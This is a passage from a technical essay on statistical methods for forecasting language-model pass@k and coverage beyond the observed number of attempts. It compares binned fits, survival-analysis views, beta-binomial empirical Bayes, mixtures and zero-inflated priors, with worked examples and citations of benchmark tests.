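| Truth | 25% | 10% |
| Left out | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| p set to 0 | 31% | 30% |
| p set to 1/(2n) = 0.005 | 12% | almost 0 |
| p set to 0.0001 | 30% | 11% |

Leaving out the zeros restricts the forecast to problems the model has already solved. It also raises the average single-attempt success rate from 19% to 28%, which an attentive analyst might notice. Substituting 1/(2n) for each zero is harder to notice because it changes that average by only 0.15 percentage points. But it halves the predicted share of unsolved problems at 200 attempts and reduces it to zero at 10,000.

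Setting p to 0.0001 gives a forecast close to the truth at 10,000 attempts, but only by luck. At 100,000 attempts, it forecasts an unsolved share of about 0.001%, when the true share is 5.7%. Any single positive value has this defect because it gives all the zero-count problems the same p, so their unsolved share falls exponentially once the number of attempts, k, is well past 1/p. A power law requires a spread of very small p values, which substituting a single value removes.

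An analyst can legitimately leave the zeros out by fitting the remaining counts with a likelihood conditioned on each count being at least one. This corrects the bias if the assumed family of distributions is right, but it discards q0, the most direct measurement of the left tail in the data.

### A bin for the zeros

Schaeffer and colleagues found a way to keep the zero-count problems without inventing a value for them. They reasoned that n attempts can't show where a problem lies between 0 and 1/n, but they do show how many problems seem to lie there. A fitted distribution should put the same share of its mass in that interval. Their estimator has four steps:

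1. For each problem, compute the observed rate c/n.
2. Divide the range of p into bins, with the zero counts in a bin that runs from 0 to 1/n, and count the problems in each bin.
3. Take a flexible family of distributions and work out how much of its mass falls in each bin. They used a Beta distribution and the similar Kumaraswamy distribution, both rescaled to end at a maximum below 1, because the highest success rates in their data were often only 0.01 or 0.1.
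4. Choose the parameters that make the observed bin counts most probable, and read the tail exponent from the fitted distribution.

A simplified fit with only two bins can be done by hand. A Beta(a, 1) distribution has a share n^(−a) of its mass below 1/n. If 30% of the problems have no success in 100 attempts, setting 100^(−a) = 0.30 gives a = 0.26. The true value in the example above was 0.24.

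The usual alternative was to estimate pass@k for every k up to n, plot its negative logarithm against k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line, and take the slope as the exponent. To compare the two methods, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known exponent, then reduced the number of problems and the number of attempts per problem. The binned estimator had about a tenth of the straight line's relative error, and reached the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less sampling. It also performed well when the artificial data came from a different family of distributions than the one it fitted.

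A tenfold difference in this error greatly affects a long-range forecast. If the true exponent is 0.3 and k is 100 times n, a 5% error in the exponent changes the forecast of R(k)/R(n), the share of the unsolved problems that remain unsolved, by about 7%, while a 50% error changes it by a factor of two.

Kazdan and colleagues explain why the straight line does so badly. It treats its points as independent, but they all come from the same attempts. For a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate of pass@k at one k determines the estimate at every other k. The line also treats the points as equally reliable, but for a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error of the estimate is about 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 at k = 100.

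On real data with the full number of attempts, the binned estimator and the straight line gave similar exponents for the Pythia models on mathematics problems, but agreed less well on the jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the sampling procedure caused the weaker agreement. The mathematics data contain 10,000 attempts at every problem, whereas the jailbreak team stopped working on a prompt once it had succeeded, or after 10,000 attempts.

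Stopping at a success distorts the observed rate c/n. If sampling ends exactly at the first success, the rate is 1/T, where T is the number of attempts, and for p = 0.01 this averages 0.047, nearly five times too high. The jailbreak team sampled in batches of 60, so the size of the distortion in their data is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest modeling the waiting time instead and correcting for the maximum number of attempts, which is the right-censored form of the problem.

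### The criticism of the binned fit

In October 2025, Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer himself, criticised the binned method. They drew 10,000 values of p uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 100 attempts at each problem, and fitted a distribution by the binned method. The fitted distribution should have been flat, but it put far too much weight near zero. A distribution with too many hard problems gives forecasts of pass@k that are too low when k is large. In real data on mathematics, programming and jailbreaks, the binned method did better than the straight line, which sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%, but it again consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

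They also objected to how the method sets the distribution's maximum, at (n + 1)/n times the highest observed rate. That formula resembles the best unbiased estimator for a uniform distribution, but nothing justifies it for a rescaled Beta. In their own tests, adding an adjustable maximum didn't improve the predictions.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not test their method on this task. Their experiment measured the exponent of the power law, which was the quantity they wanted. They describe how a fitted distribution could predict pass@k at any k. However, Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the original work made no forecasts beyond the number of attempts available, and that they extended the method themselves to compare it. An estimator can get the exponent nearly right and still forecast badly, because R(k) also depends on the constant that multiplies k^(−a).

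The bias in the uniform test comes more from the spacing of the bins than from having a bin for the zeros. Kazdan and colleagues describe the bins as logarithmically spaced and attribute the bias to their unequal widths. If every bin were 1/n wide, this test would show no bias. When p is uniform and n = 100, each of the 101 possible counts from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The formula for the maximum gives 1.01, so the range divides into exactly 101 bins of width 0.01, and a flat distribution fits them perfectly.

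### Why the limit is not sharp

A more basic objection, whatever the bin spacing, is that the method places p below 1/n when the count is zero and above 1/n when it is positive, and neither inference is reliable. With 100 attempts, a problem exactly at the limit, with p = 0.01, has no successes 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.03 has none 5% of the time. A problem with p = 0.001 has at least one success 10% of the time.

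These errors partly cancel. In the Beta(0.24, 1) example, about 33 of every 100 problems have a p below 0.01. About 5 of these have at least one success in 100 attempts, so they leave the zero bin, while 2 problems with a p above 0.01 have no successes and enter it. The count of zeros is therefore 30 instead of 33. For any power-law tail, the ratio of zero counts to problems below 1/n is close to Γ(1 + a), which is between 0.89 and 1 when a is between 0 and 1, so the sharp limit makes the left tail look slightly too thin. An estimate of a = 0.26 instead of 0.24 gives a forecast coverage of 92% at 10,000 attempts, when the truth is 90%. This error is small and in the opposite direction to the bias that Kazdan and colleagues found, so the sharp limit can't have caused that bias.

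The error is more serious when the problems are similar in difficulty. Suppose every problem has p = 0.02. By chance, 13% of them have no success in 100 attempts, so the binned distribution is fitted as if 13% of problems had p below 0.01, although none do. This treats random variation in the counts as real differences between problems. The fitted distribution then has a left tail of hard problems that do not exist, and the forecast includes them.

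Ecologists have studied the effect of setting a censoring limit at the wrong value. Tang, Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling*, analysed how much of the ground two plant families covered in 180 plots in South Africa. One family was absent from 49% of the plots and the other from 31%. To account for plants that were missing by chance, they assumed an underlying variable that is recorded as zero whenever it falls below a limit. They used a separate part of the model for plots where the plants could not grow. In simulations, they fixed the limit at wrong values. The further the limit was from its true value, the less often their 95% intervals contained the true effect of an environmental variable, and the problem was worse when the data had more zeros. The estimated direction of the effect was nearly always correct.

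Their limit has no physical meaning, so they had to choose it. With repeated sampling nobody needs to choose one, because the binomial formula gives the exact chance of a zero count at every p. If f(p) is the density of p across problems, a problem with c successes in n attempts contributes

∫ C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) f(p) dp

to the likelihood. For a zero-count problem this reduces to the average of (1 − p)^n over f, which is the model's own prediction of the unsolved share after n attempts. This average weights each value of p by its chance of producing a zero count, whereas the sharp limit of the binned method gives every value a weight of 0 or 1.

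In the two-bin example, the exact calculation replaces the condition 100^(−a) = 0.30 with Γ(1 + a) × 100^(−a) = 0.30 and recovers the true exponent of 0.24. If every problem has p = 0.02, the exact likelihood can account for the 13% of zeros by chance alone.

The exact likelihood also handles unequal numbers of attempts. A problem first solved on attempt T contributes the average of p(1 − p)^(T − 1), and a prompt with no successes in 10,000 attempts contributes the average of (1 − p)^10,000. The jailbreak data then need only an adjustment for the batches. Bins can't handle unequal attempts properly, because they group zero successes in 10 attempts with zero in 10,000, which is much stronger evidence that p is small.

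Schaeffer and colleagues gave the exact formulas for three versions of their model in appendices. According to Kazdan and colleagues, Schaeffer's team used bins because it couldn't find a form of the rescaled Beta likelihood that was practical to compute. The later paper derives one as a finite sum, but recommends the beta-binomial model, which uses an ordinary Beta distribution and gives the integral a simple closed form.

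### The first success as a survival time

Describing a zero count as a waiting time connects repeated sampling to survival analysis, which studies how long patients live or machines last. An unsolved problem corresponds to a living patient, and the first success to a death. R(k), the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts, is the share with T greater than k, so it is a survival curve.

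In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance that someone who has survived so far dies at the next step. For a single problem, the hazard is p on every attempt. For the whole set, it falls as attempts accumulate, because the easy problems tend to be solved first and those that remain have a lower average p. Medical statisticians see the same pattern when patients differ in unmeasured ways. They call this hidden difference frailty, and the easy problems correspond to the frail patients.

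The standard model of frailty gives each individual a constant rate λ drawn from a gamma distribution. For a problem with success probability p, set λ = −ln(1 − p), so that the chance of k failures is exactly e^(−λk). Let λ have density b^a λ^(a − 1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a), where a and b are positive. Averaging e^(−λk) over this density gives

R(k) = (b^a / Γ(a)) × ∫ λ^(a − 1) e^(−(b + k)λ) dλ

The integral runs from zero to infinity and equals Γ(a) (b + k)^(−a), by the same substitution that produced the power law. The gamma functions cancel, leaving

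R(k) = (1 + k/b)^(−a)

The parameter a is again the tail exponent, and b sets the number of attempts at which the power law begins. When k is much smaller than b, the curve is nearly flat on logarithmic axes. Its slope is half of a at k = b and comes close to a only when k is well above b. An evaluator whose n is not much larger than b will therefore see a curve that is still bending. *When More Sampling Hurts* derives the exact unsolved share for p following a Beta(a, b) distribution, which is nearly the same function when b is large.

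The hazard in this model is a/(b + k), so solving one more problem takes (b + k)/a attempts on average. With a = 0.33 and b = 2.7, 30% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts each, and solving one more takes about 310 attempts. After 1,000 attempts per problem, it takes about 3,000.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, from survival analysis, can also estimate R(k) without assuming any distribution, even when some problems have had more attempts than others. It multiplies together the shares of problems that remain unsolved at each stage, counting only those still being tested. Suppose 30 of 100 problems have no success after 100 attempts. The evaluator picks 15 of the 30 at random and continues to 1,000 attempts, and the model solves 5 of them. The estimate of R(1,000) is 0.30 × 10/15, or 20%.

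This works only if the decision to stop on a problem is unrelated to how hard the problem is. If the evaluator had instead continued with the 15 most promising problems, and the other 15 were impossible, the true unsolved share would be 25%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* sets each prompt's limit to be independent of the waiting time, given the prompt's features, and the paper's statistical guarantee depends on that condition.

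Unlike death in a medical study, a model's success on a problem can happen more than once, and the later successes help evaluators estimate p. An analysis that uses only the time of the first success ignores them. When every problem has had n attempts, the evaluator can instead average the survival curve over every possible order of the attempts. The averaged curve equals one minus Chen and colleagues' estimator of pass@k, and it is less noisy than the curve from any single order.

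The survival curve estimated directly from the data ends at the largest number of attempts made. Past that point, its shape is an assumption, and curves that nearly match up to 100 attempts can be very different afterward. The gamma model above gives 93% coverage at k = 10,000. If p is instead log-uniform between 0.00067 and 1, 30% of problems are still unsolved after 100 attempts, as in the gamma model, and the two curves never differ by more than 4 percentage points up to then. But no problem in the log-uniform set has a success rate below 0.00067, so coverage at 10,000 attempts is above 99.99%.

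An evaluator could try to tell the gamma and log-uniform models apart by counting the problems first solved near the end of the record. Between attempts 50 and 100, the gamma model predicts about 7 newly solved problems in a set of 100, and the log-uniform model about 9, but chance alone moves this count by 2 or 3.

More problems would separate these two curves, but they would not extend the record beyond n attempts per problem. Singh and Singh show that success counts from n attempts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n), however many problems the benchmark contains. Those moments can be calculated from the values R(1) to R(n), and vice versa, so the survival curve up to n contains all the information about the distribution of p that the counts provide.

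## Estimating the prior from all the problems together

A forecast beyond n attempts requires an assumption about how p varies across problems. The evaluator can estimate that distribution from the results on every problem in the set, then use it as the prior for the problems with zero successes.

A tutorial from Stan, a project that develops software for Bayesian statistics, explains the idea with 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. Each player had batted 45 times, and the task was to predict how often he would get a hit in the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, a rate of 0.40, and Max Alvis had 7, a rate of 0.16.

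No pooling treats the players as unrelated and estimates each one from his own record. Complete pooling assumes that all the players have the same chance of a hit, estimated at 0.27. Partial pooling assumes that the players differ but belong to one population, and it estimates that population along with the players. This pulls each player's estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Partial pooling gives estimates of 0.32 for Clemente and 0.22 for Alvis. Over the rest of the season Clemente hit at a rate of 0.35 and Alvis at 0.20, so partial pooling came closer for both than either of the other methods.

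With repeated sampling, no pooling means using the plug-in estimate or a fixed prior for each zero-count problem. The ranking method of Hariri and colleagues uses a fixed prior, which is the same for every question regardless of the results on the others. Complete pooling assumes that every problem has the same p, which fails on most benchmarks. If that p were 0.09, only about 1 problem in 12,500 would have no success in 100 attempts, but real benchmarks have many such problems. Partial pooling is the only one of the three that can estimate the left tail of the distribution of p from the data.

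### Fitting a beta-binomial model

The simplest form of partial pooling is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the counts and then treats it as known. The usual choice is the beta-binomial model, in which p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution across problems and each count is binomial given p. If a Beta density goes into the exact likelihood integral for a problem with c successes in n attempts, the powers of p and 1 − p combine, and the result is

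P(c) = C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all m problems and looks for the a and b that make the product largest. No formula gives the maximum, but a computer finds it quickly. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, needed at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core to fit this model and three more complicated ones.

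Next comes the update for each problem. A problem with c successes has the posterior Beta(a + c, b + n − c), with mean (a + c)/(a + b + n). The forecast for the whole population of problems is the average of (1 − p)^k under the fitted prior:

R(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

This ratio equals a product of k fractions, (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to k − 1. Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails after i failures in a row, so the formula generalises Laplace's rule of succession to a prior estimated from the data.

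Suppose that n is 100 and the fit gives a = 0.3 and b = 3. Then R(100) is 33%, so about a third of problems should have zero counts. R(10,000) is 8.5%, so about a quarter of those zero-count problems (8.5% / 33%) should still be unsolved after 10,000 attempts. From the same data, the plug-in estimate would put the unsolved share of all problems at 33%, and a uniform prior on each problem would put it at only 0.3%.

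The posterior mean of p for a zero-count problem is 0.3/103.3, or about 0.003. But the posterior is very skewed. Its median is only 0.0007, and the quarter of zero-count problems that remain unsolved have values of p far below that. Forecasting from the mean alone would therefore repeat the error of filling in one value for every zero.

R(k) describes a population of problems like those in the benchmark. For the benchmark itself, the evaluator knows which problems the model has solved, and can multiply the observed share of zeros by the fitted ratio R(k)/R(n). If 36 of 100 problems had zero counts instead of the expected 33, the estimated share unsolved at 10,000 attempts would be 9.1% instead of 8.5%. Tironi and colleagues note that the population and benchmark values can differ.

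### How the counts determine a

Zero counts alone cannot fix the tail exponent, because many pairs of a and b give the same share of zeros. The low positive counts supply the missing information. Dividing the likelihood for one success by the likelihood for none gives

P(1)/P(0) = na/(b + n − 1)

When n is much larger than b, this is close to a. In the example, the model predicts that out of 100 problems, 33 have no successes, 10 have one, 6 have two and 5 have three. The ratio of problems with one success to problems with none is 10/33, or about 0.3.

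Problems with exactly one success in 100 attempts mostly have a p within a few multiples of 1/100. Problems with zero successes can have a p in that range or anywhere below it. If far fewer problems have one success than zero, most of those with zero must have a p well below 1/100, and the fitted prior has a heavy left tail. With 33 problems at zero successes and only 3 at one, a would be about 0.1, and about 21% of problems would be forecast to remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts; with 20 at one instead of 3, a would be about 0.6 and the forecast about 2%. An evaluator who reports only the share of unsolved problems therefore leaves out the counts of problems with few successes, which matter most for extrapolating that share.

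The counts give little information about how the success rates of the zero-count problems are distributed below 1/n. The problems with one, two or three successes show the slope of the density near 1/n, and the problems with none show how much of the distribution lies below 1/n. The Beta formula assumes that a single power law continues from there down to zero.

An error in the estimate of a has a larger effect the further the forecast extends. Because R(k) is approximately R(n) × (n/k)^a, an estimate that is too low by d multiplies the forecast unsolved share by about (k/n)^d, and one that is too high by d divides it by the same factor. For d = 0.1, the factor is 1.26 when k is 10 times n, 1.6 when it is 100 times n and 2.5 when it is 10,000 times n.

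The likely size of d depends mainly on the number of problems. The table uses the standard large-sample approximation for the example, with 100 attempts at each problem, and assumes that the Beta model is exactly right.

| Number of problems | Standard error of a | 95% interval for R(10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.08 | 2.5% to 28% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 7% to 10% |

Extra attempts at each problem cannot replace extra problems here. Even if the evaluator knew p exactly for each of 100 problems, the standard error of a would fall only from 0.046 to 0.034, because 100 problems are still a small sample of the population.

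Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the corresponding result for the average success rate. Its variance is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / m

where τ² is the variance of p across problems. More attempts shrink only the second term. In the example τ² is 0.019 and the second term is 0.0006, so differences between problems account for nearly all the uncertainty. For a long-range forecast, though, extra attempts have a benefit that this formula doesn't capture. They bring n closer to k, and the error factor (k/n)^d shrinks as a result.

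### How easy problems distort the tail

The main weakness of the beta-binomial model is that its two parameters, a and b, have to fit every problem in the set. R(10,000) depends only on the hardest problems, but the easy ones also affect a and b, so they can change the forecast.

Suppose an evaluator replaces 20 of the example's 100 problems, chosen at random, with easy ones that the model solves in 90 of 100 attempts. The model will certainly solve all 20, so the true unsolved share at 10,000 attempts falls from 8.5% to 6.8%. But refitting the Beta distribution lowers a from 0.30 to 0.22 and b from 3 to 0.65, which raises the predicted unsolved share to about 10%. A Beta curve can cover success rates near 0.9 only if b is small, and a must then also be smaller to leave enough problems near zero.

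If the 20 replacements are instead problems that the model solves in 10 of 100 attempts, the forecast errs in the opposite direction. The true share is again 6.8%, since the model would solve these 20 as well. But a rises to 0.42 and b to about 4, which lowers the forecast to 3.6%.

In both cases the fitted model predicts the share of zero counts to within about two percentage points, so comparing it with the data at n = 100 would reveal little wrong. Starting from the observed share of zeros helps only slightly, giving 9.7% and 3.9%.

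Kazdan and colleagues prove that, as attempts at a fixed set of problems increase without limit, the fitted forecast converges to the value implied by the best-fitting Beta distribution, which they note need not equal the true coverage. Unlimited attempts would make the forecast unnecessary, but the proof shows that more data doesn't remove an error in the assumed shape.

The fitting method can increase the influence of easy problems. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates the quality of 100 candidate skills for AI agents from a handful of pass-or-fail runs each. It fits its Beta prior by the method of moments, which matches the mean and variance of the pooled results instead of maximising the likelihood. This is quick and reasonable for comparing candidates, but it suits tail forecasts badly because changing a problem's p from 0.001 to zero hardly alters the mean or the variance, while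 a few easy problems alter both.

### Mixtures and the logit-normal prior

One remedy is to let the prior have more than one part. Tironi and colleagues use a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. Each component h has a weight w_h and its own parameters, and the forecast is a weighted sum:

R(k) = Σ w_h × B(a_h, b_h + k) / B(a_h, b_h)

In the example with 20 easy problems, one component of a mixture could fit those 20 and the other could fit the rest. A mixture can also reproduce a share of unsolved problems that falls quickly at first and slowly later.

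A mixture of H Betas has 3H − 1 parameters. With n attempts per problem, the counts give only the first n moments of p, so they cannot determine the parameters unless n is at least 3H − 1. Five attempts per problem therefore allow at most two components, however many problems there are.

The choice of H also depends on the number of problems. Tironi and colleagues choose it by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises each parameter by the logarithm of the number of problems. To be selected, a second component has to improve the log-likelihood by about 0.17 per problem when there are 30 problems, but only by 0.003 per problem when there are 3,600.

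In their tests, the criterion chose a single Beta in 95% of fits. On sets of 3,600 questions, it chose a single Beta in every fit with 5 attempts per question, but two or more components in three quarters of the fits with 35 or more attempts. So on an ordinary benchmark, a mixture usually reduces to a single Beta, the model it was meant to improve on. This shows only that the data can't justify a second component, so a single Beta may still be wrong. The penalty also doesn't depend on how far beyond n the evaluator wants to forecast.

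The logit-normal prior has two parameters, like the Beta, but a different shape. It assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Stan's tutorial notes that log-odds make it easy to add predictors, such as a problem's topic or the model being tested. In the baseball data, this prior pulled the players' estimates closer together than the Beta did, with a range of 0.24 to 0.29 instead of 0.22 to 0.32.

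The two priors differ much more in the left tail. A normal distribution's tails fall off quickly, so very hard problems are rarer under a logit-normal prior than under any power law, and R(k) eventually falls faster than k^(−a) for every positive a. With μ = −3.8 and σ = 2.8, the logit-normal prior gives nearly the same unsolved shares as the Beta(0.3, 3) example after 10 attempts (63%) and 100 attempts (33%). At 10,000 attempts, it predicts 2.4% unsolved, compared with 8.5% for the Beta.

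An evaluator with a large benchmark could tell these two priors apart, because the logit-normal implies an average success rate of about 12% and the Beta 9%. But that difference comes from the easier problems, so using it to choose between the priors' tails repeats the mistake of inferring the tail from easy problems. A more cautious evaluator would report both forecasts and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

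### Putting a prior on a and b

Empirical Bayes treats the fitted a and b as exact. The credible intervals in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, for instance, are conditional on the fitted parameters, so they omit uncertainty about a and b. With 30 problems and a forecast at 10,000 attempts, this omitted uncertainty is most of the total.

Full hierarchical Bayes also puts a prior on a and b. The evaluator then computes a joint posterior for a, b and every problem's p, usually by drawing many random samples from it. Each sampled pair (a, b) implies a value of R(k), and the spread of these values shows the uncertainty in the forecast. This approach also raises the average forecast slightly, because underestimating a raises R(k) more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers R(k). In the example, the forecast rises from 8.5% to about 9% with 100 problems and about 10% with 30.

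Stan's tutorial describes the prior by its mean, a/(a + b), and its concentration, a + b, which measures how alike the items are. It gives the mean a uniform prior and the concentration a prior that favours small values. For the 18 baseball players, the 80% interval for the concentration ran from about 25 to over 200. At the low end, each player's own 45 turns at bat count for about twice as much as the group, while at the high end the group counts for several times as much as the player. Eighteen players are too few to determine how much to pool. Empirical Bayes would use one value from that range and ignore the uncertainty.

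Evaluators have begun to use such models for AI systems. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested structure, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within domains. The framework builds on generalized linear models, which usually work with log-odds for pass-or-fail results, as the logit-normal prior does. Luettgau and colleagues designed it particularly for evaluations with little data, such as those with fewer than 20 data points, and released it as software.

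*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars for pass@k over a whole dataset require a hierarchical Bayesian model of this kind, and that it is unclear how to construct an equivalent from the central limit theorem, the basis of most textbook error bars. For a single question, a posterior for p gives error bars for pass@k directly.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the HiBayES software to compare hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling whole groups of results. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. But it compared estimates of average effects, which depend little on the left tail.

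Full hierarchical Bayes accounts for uncertainty about a and b within the chosen family of distributions, but not for uncertainty about the family itself. If the evaluator fits a single Beta to a thousand problems of which a fifth are easy, the posterior for a will be narrow and centred on the wrong value, and the interval for R(10,000) may exclude the true value. Putting priors on the parameters of a mixture would address both kinds of uncertainty, but on small benchmarks the results would then depend heavily on those priors.

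### When every problem has a zero count

Sometimes no problem in the set has a single success, as when an evaluator tests a small model on very hard mathematics or a well-trained model for a rare harmful output. The pooled fit then has no low positive counts to compare with the zeros, so it loses its source of information about a.

The likelihood for such a record is R(n) raised to the power m. It approaches its upper limit of 1 as a approaches zero or as b grows, so empirical Bayes has no sensible best fit. The optimiser moves towards a prior in which every p is zero, and the forecast becomes the plug-in forecast of no progress.

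The data do limit the average success rate. For a set with average p̄, the chance that all mn attempts fail is at most e^(−mn p̄), whether the problems are alike or not. Setting this to 5% gives

p̄ ≤ 3/(mn)

which is the rule of three applied to all the attempts together. For 100 problems with 100 attempts each, the average p is at most about 0.0003. The bound covers these 100 problems only. For the population they came from, the bound can be as loose as 3/m. If the model always solved 3% of the population and never solved the rest, a random set of 100 problems would still contain none of the solvable ones about one time in twenty.

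Problem sets with the same average p can have very different coverage at 10,000 attempts. If all 100 problems have a p of 0.0003, the model will solve about 95% of them. If one problem has a p of 0.03 and the others are impossible, the average is still 0.0003, but coverage is 1%.

A prior on a and b still produces an answer, but that answer comes from the prior. Applied to these 10,000 failures, the priors in Stan's tutorial give a forecast coverage of about 1%, because they favour low concentrations, which allow success rates to differ greatly between problems. Complete pooling with a uniform prior on the common p gives about 50% from the same record.

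Information about similar problems could narrow this range. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) estimates how often a program written as a prompt will succeed, using a prior built from outside the test set. It retrieves similar tasks and programs from a collection, turns each program's results into a Beta distribution, and averages these into a mixture. It adjusts the strength of each component according to how similarly that program performs on examples from the target task, then updates the mixture with new outcomes.

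For a benchmark with no successes, an evaluator could borrow a tail exponent in the same way, from an easier benchmark or an older model. The zeros can be evidence that the new problems are harder than the old ones, but they provide almost no test of the borrowed exponent. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the two sets of problems are similar enough for their tails to have the same shape.

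### Tests against recorded attempts

Several teams have tested these methods on benchmarks that already had many recorded attempts per problem. They apply each method to a small part of those attempts, forecast pass@k, and compare the forecast with the remaining attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues used 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from three benchmarks, covering competitive programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They forecast coverage for 10 to 1,000 attempts. Across the models and benchmarks, the beta-binomial forecast came closer to the recorded coverage than the straight-line fit or the binned fit. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth that of the alternatives.

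Part of this gain comes from a different way of sampling. The two older methods used the same number of attempts on every problem. The new method used each attempt on the least-tried of the problems with the fewest successes so far, so most attempts went to problems with no successes. This doesn't bias the fit, because the choice of the next problem depends only on results already recorded and so adds no term involving a or b to the likelihood. But it makes the comparison uneven, and the team acknowledges that it can't isolate the benefit of the sampling from the real data.

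A simulation separates the effect of the likelihood from that of adaptive sampling. The team drew 64 values of p uniformly between 0 and 1, allowed 256 attempts in total, and forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts, where the true figure is about 99.9%. With equal sampling, the typical error was 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the beta-binomial. Adaptive sampling cut these errors to 5 and 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the likelihood, but the simulation contains very few hard problems and favours the beta-binomial model, because a uniform distribution is itself a Beta distribution with a = b = 1.

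The recorded data are also limited, because ten thousand attempts can't measure a p much below 1 in 10,000. The team warns that leading AI companies need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than any it could check.

In November 2026, Tironi and colleagues ran a broader test that extrapolated less far. They used 104 groups, each consisting of one model on one benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts at every problem. They randomly reordered the attempts, applied their method, the Beta mixture, to only the first few, and compared its forecasts with direct estimates from all 80. The table shows the average error in pass@60, in percentage points, when the method used 5 attempts per problem.

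| Benchmarks | Problems in each | Groups | Plug-in error | Beta mixture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions | 30 | 80 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Five other mathematics competitions | 30 to 53 | 20 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The fitted prior gained most on the largest set of questions. The criterion selected a single Beta in all of those fits, so the gain came from pooling the questions, not from the mixture. The number of questions probably explains much of the larger gain, though the models and the difficulty of the questions also differed.

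Direct estimates are more accurate than the mixture once there are enough attempts. When k was at most n, the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues had the lowest average error on all three collections. On the first four competitions, its error in pass@k was 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the mixture. Even the plug-in estimate had lower error than the mixture on both groups of competitions in that range. The plug-in estimate was also slightly more accurate for some k a little larger than n. On the five other competitions, its error in pass@60 from 40 attempts was 1.98 points, compared with 2.08 for the mixture. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator when k is at most n, and the mixture for larger k and for confidence intervals.

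On one 30-problem competition, the 95% intervals for pass@60 estimated from 5 attempts contained the 80-attempt reference for all 20 models. The intervals averaged about 25 points wide. They allow for the possibility of drawing a different set of 30 problems, but the reference used the same set, so full coverage is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks.

This test also covers only the upper part of the left tail. At k = 60, a problem with a p of 0.001 has a 6% chance of being solved, so the test result is almost the same whether the fitted prior places a problem at 0.001 or at one in a million. An accurate forecast at twelve times the observed number of attempts therefore gives limited support to a forecast at a hundred times.

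*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) uses a beta-binomial model to forecast success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 observed attempts. The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, applied empirical Bayes to three code benchmarks, CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They used the fitted priors to estimate pass@k and to judge whether more attempts were likely to help. They note that this judgment depends on the fitted prior being a good approximation. The experiments included settings where the model rarely succeeded on a single attempt and settings where it usually did. In one setting, so many problems had a p at or near zero that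 adding a separate share of impossible problems to the prior was particularly informative.

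## Problems the model may never solve

If a model has not yet solved a problem, the problem may be very hard for it or impossible. The zero count is called a sampling zero if more attempts would eventually produce a success, and a true zero if no number of attempts would. Similarly, the plots of land that Tang and colleagues studied could be empty by chance or because the ground was unsuitable.

### Why every Beta prior predicts full coverage

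The beta-binomial model assumes that no problem has a success rate of exactly zero. The share of problems it predicts will remain unsolved after k attempts is the product of the fractions (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to k − 1. Each fraction falls short of 1 by a/(a + b + i), and the sum of these shortfalls grows without limit, roughly like a ln k. The product therefore falls to zero, following the power law k^(−a) once k is large. Coverage approaches 100% for every positive a, but it can do so very slowly. With a = 0.01, halving the unsolved share takes 2^100 times as many attempts, or about 10^30.

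A mixture of Betas has the same limit, because each component's unsolved share falls to zero. The logit-normal prior also has this limit. For any distribution of p, as k grows, (1 − p)^k goes to zero where p is positive and stays at 1 where p is zero, so the unsolved share R(k) approaches the share of problems with p exactly zero. A smooth density gives no weight to p = 0, so anyone who fits one assumes that the model will eventually solve every problem, whatever the data are.

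The simplest remedy is a point mass at zero. A share π of the problems has p = 0, and the rest follow a Beta distribution:

R(k) = π + (1 − π) B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

The second term still falls like k^(−a), but the first is constant, so coverage cannot exceed 1 − π. With the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution from the earlier example and π = 10%, the limit is 90%, and coverage is 60% at 100 attempts, 82% at 10,000 and 88% at a million. Feng and colleagues give this extension for jailbreaks, where hard refusals, safety filters or restricted decoding may prevent some harmful requests from ever succeeding.

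### Two curves through the same points

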